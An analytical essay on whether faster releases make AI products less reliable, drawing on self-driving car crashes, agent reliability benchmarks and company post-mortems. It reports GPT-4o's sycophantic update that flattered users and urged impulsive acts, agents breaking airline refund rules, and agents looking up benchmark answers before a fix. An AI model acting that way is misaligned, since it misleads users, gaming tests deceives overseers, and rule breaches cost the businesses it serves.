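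Uber didn't need a death to learn that pedestrians cross in the middle of the road, though a supporter of early deployment could say that it learned from the failure. Its operators told investigators that they routinely met such pedestrians, and its trainers used dummies to rehearse the situation. The investigation shows that Uber chose to give up a safeguard to run more cars, and that a company can endanger the public before it has released any product. It doesn't establish that rivalry with other companies caused the crash.

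### Cruise's expansion and closure

Cruise, General Motors' driverless-car company, got further than Uber. In August 2023, a California regulator allowed Cruise and Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. A week later a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, and the state's Department of Motor Vehicles asked the company to halve its San Francisco fleet. Cruise was also expanding into several other cities.

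On 2 October, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which braked but ran her over. The car stopped, wrongly classified the crash as a side impact and tried to pull out of traffic, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

Three weeks later, the department suspended Cruise's driverless permits, partly because it believed the company had withheld information about the dragging. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise hired to investigate, found that staff had tried to show regulators the full video but had not told them what happened after the first impact. The firm blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators. In November 2024, Cruise admitted giving federal investigators a false report and agreed to pay $500,000. General Motors stopped funding the driverless taxi business the next month,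 citing the cost and growing competition.

The crash involved the kind of rare combination of events that testers struggle to imagine. Cruise corrected the software on 950 cars in November 2023, so on the technical side it learned from the release fairly quickly. Its handling of regulators was a separate failure, because they couldn't judge whether the cars were safe enough to stay on the road without knowing about the most dangerous thing the car had done.

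The effect of Cruise's speed is harder to determine. A rare failure is likely to happen sooner when a company runs more cars in more places, but a smaller fleet with the same software would have had the same fault. A slower company might have found the fault in simulation or discovered it on the road a year later.

### Waymo's slow start and fast growth

Waymo was slow to remove the human driver and fairly fast to expand afterwards. It began as a Google project in 2009 and opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. Its weekly rides then grew from 10,000 in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025, according to eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good*. Waymo says it uses a safety case to decide whether its cars are ready, and later checks that judgement against crash statistics.

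*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) and *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarise several comparisons of self-driving cars with human drivers. The table adds Waymo's own figures up to June 2026 and a separate study by the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS).

| Driverless miles | Who made the comparison | Outcome | Reduction |
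|---|---|---|---|
| 7.1 million | Waymo researchers | Crashes with any reported injury | 80% |
| 25.3 million | Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re | Insurance claims for injuries | 92% |
| About 50 million | IIHS | Crashes that people would normally report to police | 68% |
| 56.7 million | Waymo researchers | Crashes with suspected serious injuries or deaths | 85% |
| 271.3 million | Waymo | Crashes with any reported injury | 82% |
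| 271.3 million | Waymo | Crashes with serious injuries or deaths | 95% |

The estimated 85% reduction in serious crashes comes from a peer-reviewed paper, with a 95% confidence interval of 39% to 99%. The interval is wide because serious crashes were rare. In the latest figures, Waymo had about three such crashes, compared with 58 expected from its human benchmark. If the benchmark is right, the reduction is roughly 85% to 99% after allowing for chance variation in such a small count.

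The IIHS study, *Rise of the machines* (2026), found a smaller reduction, but it is important because Waymo didn't conduct it. According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, the researchers reviewed 736 crashes of automated vehicles from several companies and judged that only 22% were serious enough for a human driver to report. Waymo's driverless cars accounted for 64 of these. That is enough crashes to narrow the reduction to between about 60% and 76%, again treating the human rate as exact.

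Waymo seems to have achieved most of its safety advantage before widespread use, the condition that RAND had thought implausible. Its first figures, after 7.1 million driverless miles, showed 80% fewer injury crashes, and its latest, after 271.3 million, show 82% fewer. Even the larger distance is less than 0.01% of what Americans drive in a year.

Waymo may still have learned a lot from driving customers around. It moved into harder streets and new cities as it grew, so keeping the same advantage over human drivers may have required a lot of improvement. The human benchmarks also changed. Waymo had been learning on public roads long before 2020 too, but with trained operators in the cars.

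### What Waymo's crash figures leave out

The comparisons are much weaker evidence about deaths than about injuries. Waymo's total is close to RAND's 275 million miles, but RAND's figure requires a record with no deaths. In January 2025, a speeding driver in San Francisco hit several stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person in another car. If that death counts, Waymo would need about 435 million miles in total, with no other deaths, to support the same claim. Researchers could reasonably exclude it because the Waymo was standing still, but only if they also excluded such deaths from the human rate. Waymo's software has also changed many times over those miles.

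Outside researchers also question the comparison with human drivers. Jacobs, in *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026), points out that the human average includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, so the result doesn't show that Waymo is safer than an attentive driver. During the IIHS study, Waymo's service avoided highways and mostly used slower streets. Half of its crashes happened where the speed limit was below 25 miles per hour, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes.

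Human drivers don't report many of their crashes, so Waymo raises its estimate of their injury crash rate by assuming that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police. With that adjustment, human drivers have 3.77 injury crashes per million miles and Waymo has 0.67, which is 82% lower. Without it, the human rate is about 2.56, and Waymo's is still 74% lower.

Jang also found in the federal crash reports that about half of the driverless cars that crashed had no passengers, so there were fewer people to hurt. In his driverless sample, 28% of crashes injured someone, compared with 66% for human drivers. When he counted only driverless cars with passengers, the share rose to 44%. Empty cars explain about 42% of the apparent difference in severity, but they don't explain why Waymo has fewer crashes per mile.

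The IIHS found that other drivers rear-ended Waymo's cars 40% less often than they did human-driven ones, which counts against the suspicion that driverless cars brake abruptly and cause others to hit them. But crash reports leave out other kinds of harm. The Verge Today (2026) notes that the federal data rarely include cases where driverless cars block junctions or delay emergency vehicles.

Waymo has also had to correct dangerous behaviour across its fleet. In May 2025 it recalled about 1,200 cars for a software update after some had hit gates and chains. That December it announced another software recall because its cars had driven past stopped school buses. The school district in Austin, Texas, had reported 19 such incidents, five of them after Waymo said an update had fixed the problem. Federal investigators opened inquiries into the school bus incidents and into a January 2026 crash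 in which a Waymo car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. Waymo also suspended service in Atlanta when its cars had trouble with floods, according to a headline in Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026).

The school bus case shows both the strength and the weakness of fixing products after release. Waymo could send a correction to thousands of cars at once, which nobody can do with human drivers. But the first correction failed, and people outside the company had to notice. The behaviour was a serious failure even if it injured no children.

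### Tesla and the missing mileage

Tesla opened a small robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, with an employee in the passenger seat to watch the car. In January 2026 it began offering some rides there without one. Tesla's cars rely on cameras, while Waymo's also use radar and lidar, which measures distance with lasers.

Tesla's experience is relevant to RAND's argument because its customers had been using its driver-assistance software for years, and the company could collect data from far more cars than Waymo. Yet Tesla carried its first robotaxi passengers five years after Waymo opened in Phoenix, so access to more miles evidently didn't guarantee faster progress. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of learning from use, though, because Tesla was trying to drive with fewer kinds of sensors and its customers were supervising the software.

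Nobody outside Tesla can yet make a comparison for its cars like the one for Waymo's. *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint* (Hughes, 2026) notes that the IIHS study could not rate Tesla because only Waymo shared its mileage. Companies must report crashes but don't have to report mileage. Ten crashes would be alarming over 100,000 miles but excellent over 100 million.

### Which lessons apply to other AI products?

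Four companies are too few to establish that Waymo succeeded because it was careful and the others failed because they hurried. Waymo also had a very rich parent company, more sensors than Tesla and an earlier start than any of its rivals. A slow company without money might have closed before it carried any passengers.

The stronger evidence comes from particular decisions. Uber could have left Volvo's automatic emergency braking on and kept a second operator in each car while still testing on public roads, and Cruise could have told regulators everything it knew about its crash. Neither alternative would have required years of delay, although keeping two operators would have meant running fewer cars.

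By expanding its service in stages, Waymo also limited the harm an undetected fault could do. If its cars had been ten times as deadly as human drivers, they would have killed fewer than one person on average in the first 7.1 million driverless miles, compared with about 109 in a billion miles. The smaller distance was still enough to show a large difference in injuries between Waymo's cars and human drivers. Other AI developers can likewise measure common, less serious failures in a small release before they expose enough people for rare, more serious ones to appear.

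Uber's crash also shows a risk of relying on human supervision. An operator who watches a car drive correctly for hours will find it hard to stay alert. If an airline's AI refund agent makes one mistake in 500 requests, the clerk who approves its refunds will see hundreds of correct proposals between mistakes and may stop reading them closely. Adding a clerk makes the agent safer only if the airline checks that the clerk still catches errors, for example by inserting deliberate ones.

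Other parts of Waymo's success depend on the task, because failures are easier to measure in driving than in general conversation. Driving can be measured in miles, its worst failures visibly damage cars and injure people, and governments have counted human crashes for decades. A general chatbot has no agreed equivalent of a mile, and a user who follows its bad medical advice may never connect the advice with the harm. Without a count of the chatbot's failures and a human rate to compare it with, a developer can't say that its chatbot is 80% safer than a person.

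Waymo could also choose the city, the streets and the weather in which its cars drove. A language model open to the public over the internet gets questions about medicine, law and explosives on its first day, even if the developer admits only a few thousand users. Staging the release then limits how many people are exposed, but not the kinds of situation the model faces. An airline with a refund agent is closer to Waymo's position, because it can start with one route and small payments, compare the agent's errors with its clerks' errors on similar requests, and widen the agent's use as the results come in.

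## Have AI products become more reliable as releases have sped up?

Public reports of AI failures can't show whether AI products have become more reliable because, like Tesla's crash reports, they rarely include how much people used the product. Pan and colleagues therefore don't calculate failure rates from incident reports, and they want public registries to record each system's hours of use or number of tool calls.

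Researchers can avoid the problem by giving old and new models the same tasks. Rabanser and colleagues did this with 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026. They concluded that accuracy had risen quickly and reliability only slightly. Their figures support this for some aspects of reliability, but on others the weak older models scored higher than a customer would rate them.

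### How the researchers tested the agents

Rabanser and colleagues used two benchmarks. In τ-bench, the agent works for an airline and deals with a simulated customer, a booking database and a set of policies. It succeeds only if the database ends up in the correct state. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser's team used the remaining 26. They also used 165 questions from GAIA, which require browsing the web, reading files or running code. People usually get more than 90% of GAIA's questions right.

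The agents attempted each task five times. Where a model allowed it, the researchers turned off the deliberate randomness in its answers, so any remaining variation came from sources such as tiny rounding differences on busy servers. They also had another model rewrite each instruction in five ways, adding typos and abbreviations like those of real users. In addition, they made some tool calls fail and changed details such as date formats. After each task, they asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100.

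The results cover four dimensions:

- Consistency is whether the agent gets the same outcome, takes similar steps and uses similar resources each time.
- Robustness is how much of its normal accuracy the agent keeps when the wording, tools or formats change.
- Predictability is how well its stated confidence matches its results.
- Safety combines how often it breaks a rule with how serious the breach is.

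The overall reliability score is the average of the first three.

### A score for consistency

If an agent succeeds in a share p of its attempts at a task, its outcome consistency on that task is:

(2p − 1)²

| Successes in five attempts | Outcome consistency |
|---|---|
| 5 or 0 | 1 |
| 4 or 1 | 0.36 |
| 3 or 2 | 0.04 |

Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan average each task's consistency score over all tasks. Their preprint, *New Paper*, reported consistency scores of 30% to 75%, but its formula mistakenly gave zero to every task on which an agent's attempts didn't all agree. An agent that succeeded four times on a task therefore scored no better than one that succeeded three times. Four readers independently spotted the mistake. The corrected scores in Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* range from 55% to 87%, although the researchers had also added newer models and fixed their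 test software by then. One fix stopped agents from looking up answers to the GAIA benchmark in a file or on the web.

The corrected score is slightly too high. An agent that succeeded at random half the time would average 0.2 over five attempts, because some of its results would agree by chance.

More importantly, an agent can raise its consistency score by failing a task every time. On GAIA, Claude 3 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024, got 12.9% of answers right and scored 0.84 for consistency, according to Princeton University's *Benchmark* page. GPT-5.5, from 2026, got 62.8% right but scored only 0.60. The researchers deliberately designed the score this way to separate reliability from accuracy. Although staff can take over tasks that an agent always fails, few airlines would consider Claude 3 Haiku more reliable than GPT-5.5.

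### What improved and what didn't

The table compares three of the models on τ-bench, using Princeton University's *Claude 3 Haiku*, *GPT-5.2* and *GPT-5.5* pages.

| | Claude 3 Haiku | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released | March 2024 | December 2025 | April 2026 |
| Accuracy | 20.5% | 60.3% | 79.5% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.761 | 0.795 | 0.829 |
| Accuracy kept when instructions are rephrased | 100% | 87% | 100% |
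| Calibration (does confidence match accuracy?) | 0.329 | 0.728 | 0.890 |
| Discrimination (is it more confident when right?) | 0.411 | 0.567 | 0.720 |
| Attempts without a rule violation | 35.9% | 94.9% | 93.6% |
| Overall reliability | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.89 |

Outcome consistency hardly changed. The three scores correspond to 19, 20 and 21 of the 26 tasks having the same outcome on every attempt, an improvement of two tasks. The published scores fit three attempts per task rather than the five the paper describes. GPT-5.5's 79.5% is 62 successes in 78 attempts (three per task), and no number of successes in 130 attempts (five per task) would give that figure.

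The same results look better to a customer who wants the right answer every time. The chance that two attempts at the same task both succeeded rose from about 12% for Claude 3 Haiku to 53% for GPT-5.2 and 73% for GPT-5.5, because the newer models were right much more often. The chance that the two attempts had different outcomes changed less, falling from about 18% to 15% and then 13%.

Rabanser and colleagues also found that agents usually took the same kinds of action on each attempt but in a different order. This makes an agent harder to audit even when it reaches the right result. Small models were often at least as consistent as large ones, perhaps because a more capable model can do a task in more ways.

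Most agents coped well with faulty tools, but the test was fairly mild. The testing software disrupted one tool call in five, then retried each disrupted call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of success, so only about 2% of calls would have reached the agent as failures. Rephrased instructions caused more trouble. On GAIA, agents kept between 66% and 100% of their normal accuracy when instructions were rephrased.

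Calibration improved more than almost anything else, and the researchers suggest that developers may have trained for it. But on τ-bench, rising accuracy could explain nearly all of the improvement. An agent that always reported 90% confidence would score 0.31 for calibration with Claude 3 Haiku's accuracy, 0.70 with GPT-5.2's and 0.90 with GPT-5.5's, almost exactly what the three models scored. An agent's calibration score can therefore rise without the agent getting better at recognizing its own mistakes. The GAIA results are more encouraging, because GPT-5.5 scored 0.88 there and constant 90% confidence would have earned it only 0.73.

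An airline that wants its agent to send doubtful cases to a clerk needs discrimination more than calibration. Discrimination is the chance that the agent was more confident about a randomly chosen successful attempt than about a randomly chosen failed one, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than earlier ones.

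Newer models also broke far fewer rules. Claude 3 Haiku broke at least one in 64% of its τ-bench attempts, compared with 5% for GPT-5.2 and 6% for GPT-5.5. The newer models' violations were only slightly less serious on average. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common kind for all the models, which matters a lot to an airline that wants its agent to pay customers without anyone checking.

### How far reliability lags behind accuracy

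Across all 15 agents and both benchmarks, accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0% and overall reliability from 0.69 to 0.87, according to Princeton University. Reliability varies less partly because of how the researchers built the scores. An agent that nearly always fails can still be consistent, and rephrasing its instructions doesn't lower its score, so even the worst agent starts with high reliability and has less room to improve.

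A fairer comparison is how far each measure falls short of a perfect score. From Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.5, the error rate fell by about two-thirds, from 83% to 29%, while the shortfall in reliability fell by about half, from 0.31 to 0.16. Reliability still improved less than accuracy, but the difference is smaller than it appears from the raw scores. This comparison covers only two models, which come from different companies and differ in size. On GAIA alone, the researchers found GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 no more reliable than their predecessors.

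Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge several other limits. They used only two benchmarks, with one set of supporting software for each, so the same models might behave differently in a commercial product. An AI model judged the rule violations and could have made mistakes. Developers sometimes allow some randomness to get the best accuracy, which would make agents less consistent than they were in these tests. The researchers also chose the measures partly by judgement, although they settled the list before running the experiments so that the results couldn't influence it.

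### Will better models become reliable anyway?

Separate reliability scores might become unnecessary as models approach perfect accuracy, but Rabanser and colleagues expect researchers to keep designing harder benchmarks on which even the best models make mistakes.

The disagreement is partly about how accurate AI products need to be. In their essay, Rabanser and colleagues say that an agent working alone in a high-stakes job would need to be right 99.9% to 99.999% of the time before the pattern of its failures stopped mattering. For an airline with 10,000 refund requests a day, that range would mean between ten wrong decisions a day and one every ten days, compared with 100 a day at 99% accuracy.

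People also disagree about how soon agents could become reliable. The researchers concede that if reliability kept rising at the same rate, it would reach 100% in about three years. They don't expect this, because they think going from 99% to 99.9% will be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%.

Accuracy on τ-bench rose by 59 percentage points in the 25 months between Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-5.5. If it kept rising at that rate, it would reach 100% about nine months after GPT-5.5's release. If the error rate instead kept falling by the same proportion every 25 months, it would take about eight years to reach 0.1%. Two models are too few for a forecast, but anyone who expects more capable models to solve the reliability problem soon is assuming something closer to the first projection.

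### How long a task can an agent handle?

The evaluation organisation METR measures the length of the tasks that AI models can complete. It times skilled people on mostly software tasks, tests a model on the same tasks, and fits a curve showing how the model's success rate falls as the tasks take people longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, and the 80% horizon is the shorter length at which it succeeds four times in five.

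METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, released a few days earlier, had a shorter 50% horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes but a slightly longer 80% horizon of 32 minutes. A company that chose Claude Opus 4.5 for its longer 50% horizon would have gained nothing on tasks that had to succeed 80% of the time.

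These estimates were very uncertain. METR's range for the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 ran from under two hours to more than 20. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which covered a longer period, found that the 80% horizon was several times shorter than the 50% horizon but doubled about as often, roughly every seven months. On that measure, reliability was improving about as fast as capability, but from a much lower level. Even an 80% success rate is far too low for an agent that pays refunds without supervision.

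### Do newer models make fewer factual errors?

The number of false statements a model makes depends partly on how often it attempts an answer. In April 2025, OpenAI reported that its o3 model gave false answers to 33% of questions on PersonQA, a test of facts about people, compared with 16% for the older o1. o3 also gave more correct answers, and OpenAI attributed both increases to o3 making more claims overall.

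Four months later, OpenAI said that GPT-5's answers, with web search on, were about 45% less likely than GPT-4o's to contain a factual error. The two results come from different tests, so they don't form a trend. But they do show that accuracy can rise while false answers become more common, and that a later release can improve on an earlier one.

A customer-service agent has the same choice between answering every question about the refund policy and passing doubtful ones to a clerk. A developer that counts only correct answers will favour an agent that answers every question, even if customers act on the extra wrong answers.

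### Recalls of AI medical devices

Medical devices provide evidence from products in use. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2025), published in JAMA Health Forum, examined 950 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by November 2024. Manufacturers had recalled 60, or about 6%, in 182 recalls, most often because of errors in diagnosis or measurement. A recall can mean correcting the software rather than removing the device from hospitals.

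About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. Many of the recalled devices had no reported clinical validation (tests of how well they worked with patients or patients' data). Most AI devices enter the American market after the manufacturer shows that they are similar to a product already on sale, usually without a new clinical trial. The early recalls are consistent with hospitals finding faults that such a trial might have found first.

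Publicly traded companies made a little over half of the devices but accounted for more than 90% of the recalls, or at least eight times as many recalls per device as private companies. The researchers suggested that investor pressure might lead publicly traded companies to launch sooner.

The difference has other possible causes. Large listed companies sell more units of each device, so a fault has more chances to appear, and they may have more staff to find and report it. The count is also the same whether one device is recalled ten times or ten devices are recalled once each. To test the investor explanation, researchers would need to know how long each company tested its device and how many patients it was used on.

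### Why these trends can't show what caused them

Release cycles became shorter in the same years that reliability lagged behind capability. But over that period models also grew larger, developers changed their training methods, and customers gave agents more to do. None of the measurements compares the same product on fast and slow release schedules, so they can't show whether faster releases contributed to the lag.

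Several other explanations fit at least some of the evidence. People now give agents longer and harder tasks, so customers may see more failures even if the agents have improved. Agents also have more autonomy, so a mistake that a clerk would once have caught now reaches the customer. These changes could explain a rise in complaints, but not the results of Rabanser and colleagues, who gave old and new models the same tasks and tools.

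Training aimed at benchmarks is a better explanation for those results. Most benchmarks measure how many tasks a model completes, but not whether it would complete them again. A developer that trains for such scores has a reason to improve accuracy but little reason to improve consistency, however often it releases models. But competition may be one reason developers care so much about benchmark scores. In that case, commercial pressure would reduce reliability by leading developers to prioritize accuracy over consistency, and a longer release cycle alone wouldn't help.

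AI models can become more reliable even when releases are close together. GPT-5.5 came out 19 weeks after GPT-5.2 and scored higher for overall reliability on τ-bench. Nobody knows how it would have scored if OpenAI had spent another three months testing and correcting it.

A developer could measure how testing time affects reliability by making two versions of an agent from the same finished model. It would release one to a random group of business customers after two weeks of testing, and the other to another group after three months of testing and correction. Both groups would use the agent for the same kinds of refund request, with the same payment limits and staff checks, so differences in difficulty and autonomy couldn't explain the result. The developer would count failures per request and their cost over equal periods. It would also test both versions on new tasks never used in training,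 to see whether the extra months had improved the agent or only its benchmark scores.

The experiment would be feasible for common failures. If the early version failed on 1% of requests and the later one on 0.8%, the developer would need about 35,000 requests in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If both failure rates were a hundred times lower, it would need about 3.5 million in each group.

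Researchers without access to a developer's customers would have to rely on events that changed a release date for reasons unrelated to the product. For example, a rival's surprise launch might push one model out several weeks early and leave another on its original schedule. Researchers could estimate the effect of the lost testing time by comparing many such pairs, but only if developers published how long they had planned to test each model and how often it failed after release.

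## Were well-known AI product failures caused by haste?

The most detailed available evidence about why AI products fail comes from post-mortems, in which developers explain what went wrong. Haste caused a failure if the company skipped a feasible test or ignored a warning to release on time. If the company had time for the test but nobody thought of it, a longer schedule might not have prevented the failure. If no test could have found the fault, the failure supports the view that developers have to release products to improve them.

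Companies write their own post-mortems, and a company facing lawsuits has a reason not to admit that it rushed. Still, the companies' disclosures about their tests are fairly specific, and some are embarrassing.

### The update that made ChatGPT flatter its users

OpenAI released a sycophantic update to GPT-4o on 24 and 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

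OpenAI could have tested for this. Its staff had already been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o, its published rules for the model discouraged flattery, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance. But none of this work had become part of the launch process. Some of the expert staff who tried the update said it felt slightly off, though they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. Automated tests had gone well, and users in an A/B test liked the new version. OpenAI weighed these results against the staff's impressions and launched the update, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

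OpenAI said it launched because users approved, and it mentioned no deadline or rival. More time alone would not have helped, because another month of the same A/B test would mostly have collected more approval from people who enjoyed the flattery. The larger problem was that the safety tests that could block a launch mainly covered harm by malicious users. OpenAI also tested for invented facts and deception, but used those tests more to track progress than to block releases.

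Commercial pressure may have played a less direct part. OpenAI gave more weight to users' approval than to its own experts' doubts, and users' approval matters a great deal to a company that wants them to come back. OpenAI had also released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in less than a year, so another may have seemed routine.

OpenAI fixed the problem quickly. It monitored early results for two days and by Sunday saw that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation, and on Monday it began a rollback that took about 24 hours. But the update had reached everyone before the monitoring began. Releasing it first to 1% of ChatGPT's weekly users would have limited the initial exposure to about five million people. Staff would still have had to look beyond users' approval to notice the problem,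 because the A/B test was also a small release and had not revealed it.

OpenAI said one of its biggest lessons from the faulty update was how many people had started using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. Laboratory tests of the model could not have shown how people use it, but OpenAI could have learned this without releasing the update, because people were already asking the previous version for such advice.

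OpenAI then changed its launch rules, but it did not set a longer minimum testing period. Problems with a model's behaviour, including deception and unreliability, can now block a launch even if the measurements look good. OpenAI also said it would test for sycophancy, give hands-on testing more weight, sometimes let volunteers try a version before launch, and announce even small updates along with their known limitations.

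### What the Raine lawsuit alleges about GPT-4o's testing

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. He died two weeks before the sycophantic update, so it can't have contributed. His parents' lawsuit concerns the design of GPT-4o itself, which OpenAI launched in May 2024. Their lawyer, Jay Edelson, told Fortune (2025) that the case would be about whether OpenAI "rushed a dangerous version of ChatGPT to market".

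In their *First Amended Complaint*, filed in October 2025, the parents allege that Sam Altman moved the launch forward to 13 May 2024 after learning that Google would present a new model the next day. They also allege that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety testing into one week, and that Altman personally overruled staff who asked for more time.

The family's lawyers took the one-week figure from press reports. They also quote an OpenAI employee who said staff had "planned the launch after-party prior to knowing if it was safe to launch". Another family's lawsuit, the *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), repeats the figure and the quotation but adds no independent evidence for either. When the reports first appeared in 2024, OpenAI acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its staff but denied cutting corners on safety.

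If the allegations are true, OpenAI rushed the release because of a rival's launch date, over its own staff's objections. The complaint contains evidence both for and against the idea that the missing weeks would have exposed the danger to Raine.

OpenAI's own later results are the strongest evidence that a test could have found the problem. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it also published new test scores for GPT-4o. On questions about self-harm instructions, GPT-4o had scored 100% when testers sent a single message and judged the reply, but it scored 73.5% in conversations with several messages. The family's lawyers infer that OpenAI had relied almost entirely on single-message tests before the launch. The longer test may also have used harder questions, so the length of the conversations may not explain the whole gap. But OpenAI acknowledged that month that its safeguards could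 become less reliable in long conversations, and a developer can test long conversations with its own chatbot without any new science.

Even with more time, OpenAI might not have run that test. According to the complaint, staff on the preparedness team called the testing "squeezed", but that team assesses catastrophic risks rather than how a chatbot treats a distressed teenager. The family's lawyers also argue that the death was "the predictable result of deliberate design choices". They say that ChatGPT was once required to refuse requests about self-harm, and that five days before the launch OpenAI replaced this rule with guidance to let users feel heard and not to "change or quit the conversation". The new guidance also called for crisis resources and forbade encouraging self-harm. If OpenAI knew the danger when it chose this approach, longer testing would have helped only if the results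 had changed that decision.

OpenAI also had eleven months between the launch and Raine's death to learn from public use. The family alleges that OpenAI's systems detected the severity of his messages but never ended a conversation. If that is right, the company failed to act on what it could have learned both before and after release. In its November 2025 answer to the lawsuit, OpenAI denied responsibility, blamed misuse of ChatGPT and said the chatbot had directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times.

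In late January 2026, San Francisco judge Stephen Murphy ordered that Raine's case and similar lawsuits against OpenAI be handled together. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) counted 13 cases, while MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) counted 12 and reported that they would pause until a trial judge was assigned. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from its consumer app on 13 February, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*. On 1 December, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* described families still waiting to learn whether OpenAI could be held legally responsible. If the lawsuits lead OpenAI to disclose which tests it planned for GPT-4o and which it dropped, those records will be better evidence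 about haste than any post-mortem.

### Three faults in Anthropic's servers

In August and early September 2025, some of Claude's answers got worse, although Anthropic had not changed the models. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traced the problem to the servers and software that run the models.

From 5 August, a routing error sent some requests for the model Claude Sonnet 4 to servers that Anthropic was preparing for much longer documents. At first this affected 0.8% of requests. On 29 August, engineers made a routine change to how the servers shared traffic. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the error affected 16% of requests. About 30% of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong servers.

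On 25 August, engineers introduced a configuration error that occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The third fault came from an attempted repair. In December 2024, Anthropic had found that its software sometimes dropped the most likely next word, and had added a workaround. In August 2025, its engineers removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the cause, and the removal exposed a deeper bug.

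The routing error shows why tests of average quality can miss a fault that affects few requests. Suppose Claude normally succeeds at 80% of tasks and every misrouted request fails, which is worse than what happened. If 0.8% of requests were misrouted, the success rate would fall to 79.4%, and Anthropic would need to compare about 62,000 tasks from before the error with as many from after it to have an 80% chance of noticing the drop. If 16% were misrouted, about 180 tasks from each period would be enough. Anthropic could have caught the error at its peak with a small, continuous test on its live servers, but it began running such tests only afterwards. It could have caught the error much earlier by checking directly whether each request had gone to the right kind of server.

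Claude often recovered from isolated mistakes and still completed test tasks, which also helped hide the faults. Anthropic's privacy rules limited which conversations its engineers could read. Because each fault affected different users on different systems, users' complaints seemed to contradict each other.

Anthropic did not mention a deadline. The faults came from changes to the servers, so a longer wait between models would not have prevented them. But its engineers had commercial reasons for some of the complexity. They ran Claude on three kinds of chip to serve more customers, and used a faster, approximate method of choosing words, which contained the deeper bug. While investigating, they found that the exact method was no longer much slower, and switched to it.

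### Why Claude Code got worse in 2026

Seven months later Anthropic published another post-mortem, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. Users had complained for weeks that Claude Code was performing badly, and some had cancelled their subscriptions. A senior AI executive at the chipmaker AMD called Claude Code "unusable for complex engineering tasks", according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic blamed three changes to the software around the model.

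| Change | In effect (2026) | What Anthropic's checks had shown |
|---|---|---|
| Less reasoning before each answer, by default | 4 March to 7 April | Slightly worse answers, much less waiting |
| Deleting old reasoning when a user returned after an hour | 26 March to 10 April | No problem found |
| An instruction to write shorter messages | 16 to 20 April | No loss of quality in several weeks of tests |

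Anthropic knew the first change would make answers slightly worse. Claude Code had sometimes reasoned for so long that it appeared to have frozen, and the company thought users would accept the drop in quality in exchange for speed. Users preferred the better answers, which Anthropic could only have learned from them. But it could have asked a small group first, instead of changing the default for everyone and taking a month to reverse it.

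The second change contained a bug. Claude Code keeps a record of its reasoning so that it can check why it made each edit. The software should have deleted the old part of that record once, but it did so at every later turn in the session, which made Claude forgetful and repetitive. Human and AI reviewers missed the bug, as did several kinds of automated test. Anthropic's own staff also missed it while using the product, because two unrelated internal changes happened to hide it from them. A tester could have found it by thinking to leave a session idle for an hour, send several messages and check what remained in the record.

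After the repair, Anthropic asked two of its models to review the faulty code. Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug when it could see all the related code, but the older Opus 4.6 did not. Anthropic already knew which changes to show them, so this was easier than finding an unknown bug. Still, the result suggests that fast progress in models could improve reliability by giving developers better tools for checking their own software.

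The third change was a limit of 25 words between actions and 100 words in most final answers. Anthropic tested it for several weeks before releasing it alongside Opus 4.7. That was enough time, but the tests were too narrow. The company ran a broader set only when it was investigating the complaints, and one of those tests showed a 3% drop in quality. A drop that small is hard to detect. If it meant a fall from 80% to 77% of tasks completed, a developer would need to run about 2,900 tasks on each version to have an 80% chance of noticing it.

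All three changes were meant to make answers faster, shorter or less demanding to compute. The Decoder linked the problems to a shortage of computing power across the AI industry, but Anthropic did not give that explanation. If that explanation is right, commercial pressure contributed by encouraging Anthropic to spend less on serving customers, rather than to release a product sooner.

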